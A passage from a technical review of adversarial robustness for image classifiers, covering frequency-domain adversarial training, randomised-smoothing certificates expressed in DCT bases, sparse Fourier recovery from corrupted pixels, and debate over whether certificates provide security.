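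A weak attack would produce the same result. Adding the extra goal even raised accuracy under one lighting attack that rarely misled the small network. This suggests that the two goals interfered. An attacker could instead choose one group at a time, optimise against that group's layers while keeping the prediction in place, and use whichever of the six perturbations worked best. Bryniarski and colleagues' method, which removes the part of each step that harms the other goal, would also be a stronger test.

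The ordinary evaluation has similar limits. It used 100 steps of APGD without the rest of AutoAttack, so it had no query-based attack to check for gradient masking. The choice of group changes abruptly, so the attacker has to replace it with a smooth approximation to get gradients. Most of the colour attacks ran for only the ten steps used in training.

A further experiment added two attacks, one that bends the image and one that moves it along directions typical of natural images. TaFD averaged 53.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.8% on CIFAR-100 across five attacks. But TaFD appears to have been retrained with the added attacks, so the result shows that the design can handle a broader set of attacks but doesn't show that it resists attacks absent from training.

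### Medical scans

Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation*, apply frequency-domain training to a different task, labelling every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) of a medical scan with the organ it belongs to. They score the networks with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the size of the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the combined size of the two regions. A perfect match scores 100%.

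The attack perturbs a scan only by coarsening selected details, using rounding like JPEG's. It divides the scan into cubes, applies a three-dimensional DCT to each, and rounds the coefficients to multiples of set step sizes. The attacker starts with steps of 1 and adjusts them, up to a fixed maximum, to increase the network's error. A second term in the objective keeps the altered scan structurally similar to the original.

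The attack was stronger in three dimensions. On the UNETR network, rounding each slice separately lowered the Dice score from 74.3% to 61.7%, while rounding 8×8×8 cubes lowered it to 52.5%. With cubes 32 voxels wide, the score fell to about 32%.

To train against this attack, Hanif and colleagues use a loss that adds the errors on clean and attacked scans to a penalty for differences between the network's two outputs. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the outputs' DCT coefficients. Unlike an ℓ2 penalty, this ℓ1 penalty depends on the choice of basis.

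The table shows Dice scores on Synapse, a set of abdominal scans. UNETR++ is a later network, and the voxel attack is PGD with a budget of 4 grey levels.

| Network | Training | No attack | Voxel PGD | Frequency attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNETR | Ordinary | 74.3% | 62.7% | 32.2% |
| UNETR | Against voxel PGD | 73.5% | 65.5% | 42.5% |
| UNETR | Against the frequency attack | 75.7% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
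| UNETR++ | Ordinary | 84.7% | 77.5% | 45.3% |
| UNETR++ | Against voxel PGD | 75.4% | 67.8% | 38.2% |
| UNETR++ | Against the frequency attack | 82.7% | 70.6% | 78.2% |

Training against the frequency attack gave strong protection against it, with little or no drop in scores on clean scans. Hanif and colleagues conclude that it also protects against voxel attacks, which the training did not include, but the evidence for this is mixed. Under voxel PGD, UNETR's score rose by only 3 points and UNETR++'s fell by 7.

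Voxel training did even worse on UNETR++, which became 10 points more vulnerable to voxel PGD than a network with no defence. Adversarial training should not normally have this effect, so the voxel-trained networks may be a poor baseline. The voxel attack was also fairly weak, lowering the ordinary networks' scores by only 7 to 12 points, and the Synapse test set contains just 12 scans.

The frequency attack may have had a larger budget as well. A step of up to 20 can move a coefficient by 10. If the DCT preserves length and uses the same scale as the voxels, the root-mean-square change can reach 10 grey levels, compared with 4 for the voxel attack. The change would usually be smaller, because many coefficients start close to zero.

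### The best pixel-trained classifiers

Networks trained only against pixel attacks have improved greatly since Awasthi and colleagues' experiment. RobustBench measures their robustness mainly with AutoAttack and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. It excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation when classifying an image, because such defences often only mask the gradients.

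Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compare several leading training methods, most of which use millions of synthetic images made by a diffusion model. Huang and colleagues also train the classifier's internal features to resemble those the diffusion model computes as it removes noise. These features respond less to high frequencies than those of an ordinarily trained classifier.

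The table below sets these CIFAR-10 networks beside the methods described earlier. The robust accuracy is for ℓ∞ attacks on pixels.

| Network and training | No attack | Under attack | Budget and test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, multiplicative weights | 80.7% | 39.1% | 15/255, 40-step PGD |
| ResNet-34, TaFD | 93.7% | 34.4% | 8/255, 100-step APGD |
| Wide ResNet, no synthetic images | 84.6% | 55.3% | 8/255, AutoAttack |
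| Wide ResNet, 20 million synthetic images | 92.4% | 67.3% | 8/255, AutoAttack |
| Vision transformer, 50 million synthetic images | 94.4% | 71.3% | 8/255, AutoAttack |
| The same transformer, with diffusion features | 95.1% | 72.0% | 8/255, AutoAttack |

The 72.0% is among the highest published figures but may not be the highest, because the comparison omits at least one leading model from a 2024 scaling study. The multiplicative-weights network was tested with almost twice the perturbation budget, so its 39.1% is weak evidence of how it would rank. TaFD had less than half the robust accuracy of the best transformer, despite a weaker test at the same budget. Its broader coverage greatly reduces its protection against pixel attacks, although part of the gap is due to a smaller network and far less training data.

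More data and larger networks have also nearly removed the usual loss of accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images. The best transformer classifies 95.1% of these images correctly, about the same as an ordinarily trained ResNet. Its training used 50 million generated images and ran for 2,000 epochs, compared with 200 epochs for the network trained without synthetic images. An ordinarily trained transformer with the same resources might be more accurate still. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, Huang and colleagues' two networks had about 76% accuracy on unattacked images and 56% robust accuracy.

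These networks resist some attacks they were not trained on. The CIFAR-10 transformer kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, although it was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. The same figure holds for an ℓ2 budget on DCT coefficients, so it also applies to any attack that changes each coefficient by at most 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009. This limit is only about a seventh of the one Awasthi and colleagues used, and the comparison includes no larger ℓ∞ attacks on coefficients.

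Two networks can be similarly robust to the attack used in training but differ in their robustness to other attacks. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues' convolutional network and transformer reached 56.4% and 55.5% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, but 47.6% and 55.8% under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2. Kouni and colleagues' Gabor-frame results also suggest that networks from RobustBench remain vulnerable to perturbations outside the pixel cube.

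The two lines of work could be combined. Multiplicative weights only determine which attack to run on each batch, so a trainer could use them with synthetic images and a modern transformer. Testing that network against strong pixel and DCT attacks, and against attacks not used in training, would show how much of the gap between pixel and DCT robustness comes from the choice of training attacks and how much from the limited data and networks of 2020.

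## Guarantees of robustness stated in a frequency basis

Robust accuracy can fall whenever someone finds a better attack. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the classifier's prediction on a given image, so it also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. For large networks, the usual way to obtain a certificate is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label.

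### Voting over noisy copies

Let f be any classifier, and let the smoothed classifier g return the label that f most often gives to x plus Gaussian noise. The noise is independent at every pixel and has standard deviation σ. Suppose f returns the most common label with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g then keeps the same label under every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

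R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For example, if σ is 0.5 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. An attacker making a change of this size could move one pixel value by 163 grey levels, or spread the change over a 224×224 colour image, with a root-mean-square change of 0.42 grey levels.

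The proof works because a perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape. The shift lowers the probability of the top label most when f's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. The probability then falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which reaches one half in the example when ‖δ‖₂ is 0.64. Since a classifier with such a boundary could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

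Nobody can compute those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them by sampling, and the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, so the largest radius that 1,000 samples can certify at that confidence is 2.46σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.

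Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius at least as large as the one stated. Cohen and colleagues report these figures for ImageNet:

| ℓ2 radius | Root-mean-square change, in grey levels | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
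| 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

Guo and colleagues' white-box attack needed a change of about 1.3 grey levels to fool an ordinary ImageNet network. The smoothed classifier had a guarantee against changes of that size on about a fifth of the images. A pixel limit of 4/255 allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the table.

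### The same certificate in pixels and coefficients

Gaussian noise with covariance σ²I in pixels has covariance D(σ²I)Dᵀ = σ²I in DCT coefficients, because DDᵀ = I for an orthonormal transform. A Gaussian distribution depends only on its mean and covariance, so adding the noise to coefficients produces the same distribution of noisy images as adding it to pixels. A given classifier therefore has the same p_A, p_B and R in both bases. The transform also preserves ℓ2 length, so the certificate covers the same perturbations. In their work on low-rank representations, Awasthi and colleagues state this as a proposition for any classifier, smoothed or not.

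The equality fails for transforms that change lengths. If a transform can stretch a perturbation by a factor of up to A, a radius of r in its coefficients guarantees only r/A in pixels. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) describes the same problem for sound. Adding noise to extracted features can give a radius that looks larger than the one from adding noise to the waveform, but the two radii cover different kinds of change. The paper recommends that researchers report where they add the noise and how they process the signal afterwards.

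A defender can put JPEG compression, a low-pass filter or any other fixed processing between the noise and the network without changing the formula for the radius, because the proof allows any classifier f. Gradient masking can't inflate the radius, because the proof doesn't use gradients.

The usual formula can give a false certificate when a defender discards some of the noisy copies, for example by running a spectral detector on each one and counting votes only among those that pass. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows this with a one-dimensional example. The noise has σ = 1, and the filter keeps only values below −1, which get label 0, and values above 1, which get label 1. From an input of −0.1, 18.4% of noisy copies land in the lower region and 13.6% in the upper one, so label 0 gets 57.6% of the retained votes. Putting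 that share into the formula gives a certified radius of 0.19, but the majority label changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

Counting the discarded copies in the total corrects the error. With p_A = 0.184 and p_B = 0.136, the formula then gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the incorrectly calculated radii for a published confidence filter. They prove that the shares among retained copies are safe to use if the retained region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The region is convex if every coefficient must lie within a fixed range, but not if a coefficient's absolute value must exceed a threshold.

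### Projecting away most of the noise

Discarding some directions can improve the certificate, though a change of basis alone doesn't. Most of a photograph's content lies in relatively few directions, while the noise spreads equally over all of them. Awasthi and colleagues therefore project each noisy CIFAR-10 image onto 200 of the 1,024 directions in each colour channel before classifying it. For their ℓ2 certificates, they choose these directions by principal component analysis, not by frequency.

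Noise over n pixels has a typical length of σ√n, and projecting it onto r directions reduces that length to σ√r. With n = 1024 and r = 200, the defender could raise σ by a factor of √(1024/200) = 2.26 before the network received as much noise as without the projection. Half that factor gave the best results. The added noise was then 13% stronger than usual, but the noise reaching the network was half as long as without the projection. With a certified accuracy of at least 35% at radius 1.0, the projected classifier correctly classified about 65% of unattacked images, compared with about 50% for an earlier method that trained smoothed classifiers adversarially. The earlier method did better at very small radii because the projection removes a little of the image.

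The projection also fully protects against changes in the discarded directions, because those changes never reach the network. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that attackers can fool ordinary classifiers using directions that contribute nothing to accuracy, and that projection removes this weakness. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the method certifies regions orders of magnitude larger in volume than earlier smoothing methods do. As in the Gabor-frame comparison, volume is a poor measure of robustness, because the region can grow in directions an attacker doesn't need.

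Filtering suits radio signals particularly well because clean signals occupy narrow bands, while attacks tend to spread over the spectrum. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) combines a spectral filter with smoothing to identify how radio signals are modulated, and was more accurate than either smoothing alone or adversarial training. Photographs are harder to filter because low-frequency attacks put their energy in the same frequencies as the picture's content.

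Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces noise in a similar way. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (Goli and Farnia, 2024) divides an ImageNet picture into about 1,000 patches of similar colour and replaces each pixel with its patch's average. With 50 pixels in a patch, the noise falls by a factor of about 7. The patches follow the outlines of objects, so they can preserve edges that a low-pass filter would blur. If the defender chooses the patches from the noisy copy, the procedure is part of f and the usual certificate applies. If the choice depends on the clean input, an attacker may also change the patches, and the proof needs an extra condition on how quickly they can change with the input.

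### From an ℓ2 radius to a limit on each coefficient

For n coefficients, the conversion described earlier turns an ℓ2 radius of R into an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is 55.4. Other researchers have proved that smoothing can't do fundamentally better in the worst case, but Awasthi and colleagues point out that images are not the worst case. They apply a projection Π to the DCT coefficients and replace √n with a smaller number:

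‖Π‖∞→2 = the largest value of ‖Πz‖₂ when no entry of z exceeds 1 in absolute value

Suppose that changing the coefficients by z changes the label. The network receives only the projected image, and projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so changing the coefficients by Πz also changes the label. The ℓ2 certificate then implies that Πz has ℓ2 length at least R. This length is at most ‖Π‖∞→2 times the largest absolute entry of z, so that entry must be at least R/‖Π‖∞→2.

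With four coefficients and no projection, the divisor is 2. Keeping only the first two coefficients lowers it to 1.41, which raises the guaranteed limit per coefficient by 41%. Keeping only the single direction (½, ½, ½, ½) leaves the divisor at 2, because the perturbation (1, 1, 1, 1) passes through unchanged. To lower the divisor, the projection therefore needs directions that each involve few coefficients.

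The full procedure has four steps:

1. Find 200 directions for each colour channel in the DCT basis. Ordinary principal component analysis supplies some of them, and a sparse version, which favours directions with few non-zero entries, supplies the rest.
2. Calculate an upper bound on ‖Π‖∞→2. Try different mixtures of the two kinds of direction, and keep the one with the smallest bound among those that preserve enough of the picture.
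3. Train a smoothed classifier behind this projection.
4. For each test image, find the ℓ2 radius by sampling and divide it by the bound.

Calculating the norm exactly is NP-hard, and an estimate that was too low would make the certificates false. The second step therefore gives each coefficient a positive weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to n, and finds the smallest λ for which

zᵀΠz ≤ λ · Σ αᵢzᵢ² for every z

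The left side equals ‖Πz‖₂². If no entry of z exceeds 1, the right side is at most λn, so the norm is at most √(λn). Equal weights give λ = 1 and the original bound of √n. The algorithm then finds the z that makes the inequality tightest, raises the weights where that z's entries exceed 1, and repeats. Every round gives a valid bound, so the algorithm can stop at any time and keep the smallest bound.

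The bound was 30.2 for CIFAR-10 and 30.0 for CIFAR-100, so the same ℓ2 radius guarantees a per-coefficient limit about 1.8 times as large as without the projection. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 gives a limit of 0.033 instead of 0.018, or about 8 grey levels instead of 5. Awasthi and colleagues found significantly higher certified accuracy than for the earlier method with its radii divided by 55.4, on both datasets and over a range of training settings.

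These guarantees limit the change to each DCT coefficient, and their advantage disappears when the limit is on each pixel instead. Any projection that keeps the constant component in all three colour channels leaves a uniform brightening of the image unchanged, so its norm measured in pixels is still √n, and a low-pass projection gives no improvement. The argument for limiting coefficients is that a large change to one of them can be visible even when no pixel changes by more than 0.09. The evidence for this is a few example images, and 0.09 is nearly three times the usual pixel limit.

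### Different noise at different frequencies

Smoothing can use stronger noise in some directions than in others. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, multiply the noise by an invertible matrix Σ and prove that the label stays the same under any perturbation δ for which ‖Σ⁻¹δ‖ is at most the certified radius for the original noise. They set the noise strength separately for each pixel, using a neural network in two of their three versions, and report certified accuracy up to 182.6% higher than earlier methods at large radii.

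The theorem also covers noise shaped by frequency. If S is a diagonal matrix with one noise strength sₖ for each frequency, choosing Σ = DᵀSD gives the guarantee

Σ (Dδ)ₖ² / sₖ² ≤ R², summed over the frequencies k

where R is now the radius for noise with σ = 1. Suppose the strength is 0.25 at low frequencies and 1 at high ones, with p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1 as before. R is then 1.28. The certificate covers purely high-frequency perturbations up to 1.28 long but purely low-frequency ones only up to 0.32.

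An attacker who may use any frequency can choose the low ones, where the noise is weakest, so the guaranteed radius against all perturbations is 0.32. Hong and colleagues prove that, for independent noise in general, the guaranteed radius shrinks with the smallest noise strength. Uniform noise of 0.25 would give the same 0.32 if the votes were the same, and the votes would probably be no worse because the image would contain less noise. The extra high-frequency noise is therefore useful mainly when the attacker's budget differs by frequency, as in Deng and Karam's perceptual limits.

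A defender might also want to fit the noise to each image's spectrum, but then an attacker who changes the image can also change the noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that certification remains valid when the noise level depends on the image, as long as that level is constant throughout the certified region. The defender therefore needs two certificates, one for the noise level and one for the label, and the chance that either is wrong is at most the sum of their error rates.

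*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) builds a low-pass DCT mask into the network. Setting coefficients to zero can't increase the distance between two images, so the mask doesn't amplify perturbations. This makes it easy to include in a network with a known limit on amplification, and that limit gives a certificate. For example, if the top label leads by 1 and a perturbation can reduce that lead by at most twice its own length, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 changes the label. The paper justifies the mask by saying that attackers hide perturbations at high frequencies. Attackers can avoid those frequencies, but the mask still won't amplify their perturbations.

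### Recovering an image from a few corrupted pixels

The sparse Fourier method in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* assumes that the attacker may change up to t of an image's n pixels by any amount, as with a sticker or graffiti. The defender knows t but not which pixels have changed, and tries to recover the image's k largest frequency coefficients.

The method assumes that those k coefficients contain nearly all of the image. Formally, the length of the remaining coefficients, called the tail, must be at most a small fraction of the total length. By the uncertainty principle described earlier, a sum of a few waves can't be concentrated in a few pixels, so the algorithm can separate the picture from the corruption. It starts with an estimate of zero for both and repeats two operations:

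1. Subtract the estimated corruption from the received image, transform the result and keep the k largest coefficients.
2. Convert the previous estimate of the coefficients back to pixels, subtract it from the received image and keep the t largest differences as the new estimate of the corruption.

If t is at most a constant times n/k, the error in any one of the recovered coefficients is at most a constant times √(t/n) times the length of the tail. The ℓ2 error over all k coefficients is at most a constant times √(kt/n) times that length. Neither bound depends on the size of the attacker's changes. No comparable method could work against an ℓ∞ budget, because an attacker could then change every pixel slightly and build the perturbation from the same waves as the picture.

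The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with networks trained on pictures reduced to their 40 or 35 largest coefficients.

| Images and attack | Accuracy, no attack | Under attack | After recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 30 pixels changed | 98.7% | 41.0% | 86.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 pixels changed | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner attack on few pixels | 99.0% | 0% | 72.8% |
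| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner attack on few pixels | 87.8% | 0% | 85.7% |

The theorem doesn't explain these results, because the images are too small for it to apply. Working out the constants from the proof shows that a two-dimensional DCT needs k × t to be below about n/1,000. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the proof doesn't cover even one corrupted pixel. With 40 coefficients, the image would have to be about 200×200 for the proof to cover one. The algorithm works beyond the proven range, but the evidence for this is only experimental. The attacks also didn't take the recovery step into account, and in the Carlini–Wagner tests the defender knew how many pixels the attacker had changed in each image.

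Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only an approximate image, not a correct label. A defender could address this by smoothing the classifier that labels the recovered image. For example, if the recovery error is at most 0.3 and the certified radius around the recovered image is 0.4, the label must match the one for the uncorrupted compressed image.

Adversarial patches on ImageNet are too large for the basic method, so a variant searches for the block whose removal leaves the sparsest spectrum. This variant raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on patched images from 12.0% to 59.7%, compared with 76.4% on unpatched images, but it also has no guarantee.

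### Weakness on low-frequency corruptions

*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) tests smoothed classifiers on images with common corruptions and measures the average certified radius, assigning a radius of zero to misclassified images. It groups the corruptions by spectrum. The high-frequency group includes noise and JPEG artefacts, the middle group mainly blur, and the low-frequency group fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness or contrast.

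| Training | Images | Clean | High | Middle | Low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | CIFAR-10 | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Gaussian noise | ImageNet | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |
| FourierMix with consistency penalty | CIFAR-10 | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 |
| FourierMix with consistency penalty | ImageNet | 0.750 | 0.567 | 0.387 | 0.239 |

With ordinary noise training, low-frequency corruptions reduced the average certified radius by 35% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on ImageNet. Adding single Fourier waves to CIFAR-10 images gave the same pattern for three training methods. Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training noise, which has a flat spectrum. A photograph's spectrum falls steeply with frequency, so relative to the image, the network trains mostly on high-frequency disturbances. Krishnamachari and colleagues' adversarially trained network,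 which had no certificate, showed a similar weakness by performing badly in simulated fog.

FourierMix, their remedy, varies training images across the whole spectrum by scaling each wave's amplitude by a random factor and shifting its phase. It then mixes these versions with geometrically altered copies and penalizes the network for inconsistent predictions across them. The radii grew, but on ImageNet the low-frequency group's radius was still 68% below that of clean images. A simpler consistency penalty with Gaussian noise alone had already raised that group's radius from 0.155 to 0.220, so FourierMix added little for that group.

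These results are consistent with the certificates, which are still valid around each corrupted image. Fog is a much larger change than the certificates cover. Brightening every pixel of a 224×224 colour image by one grey level is a perturbation of length 1.52, more than twice the average radius of 0.600 on clean ImageNet pictures. The same applies to a small rotation, which can change many pixels by a lot.

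### The dispute over security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certification does not yet amount to security, even for perturbations of the kind it covers. A certificate gives a distance within which the label stays the same, but doesn't show that the label is right. A classifier that labels every picture a cat would have an unlimited radius everywhere. More importantly, an already attacked image can also have a certificate. If an attacker moves a picture by 2.0, well into the region of a wrong label, the smoothed classifier may certify that wrong label with a radius of 0.5.

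They also warn that attackers can use a certificate to learn how much they must change an image before its label can change, and can then skip smaller changes. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Operators who read "guaranteed" may also drop other protections.

Cullen and colleagues also claim that the only reliable information a certification technique currently gives an operator is the absence of a certificate. That is too strong if the operator can limit how much an attacker changes an image. Suppose the limit is 0.4 and the received image has a certified radius of 0.5. The original image lies within that radius, so the classifier would have given it the same label. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant in this case, but stress that it may still be wrong. In practice, an operator who accepts uploaded files cannot enforce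 such a limit, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who exceeds it.
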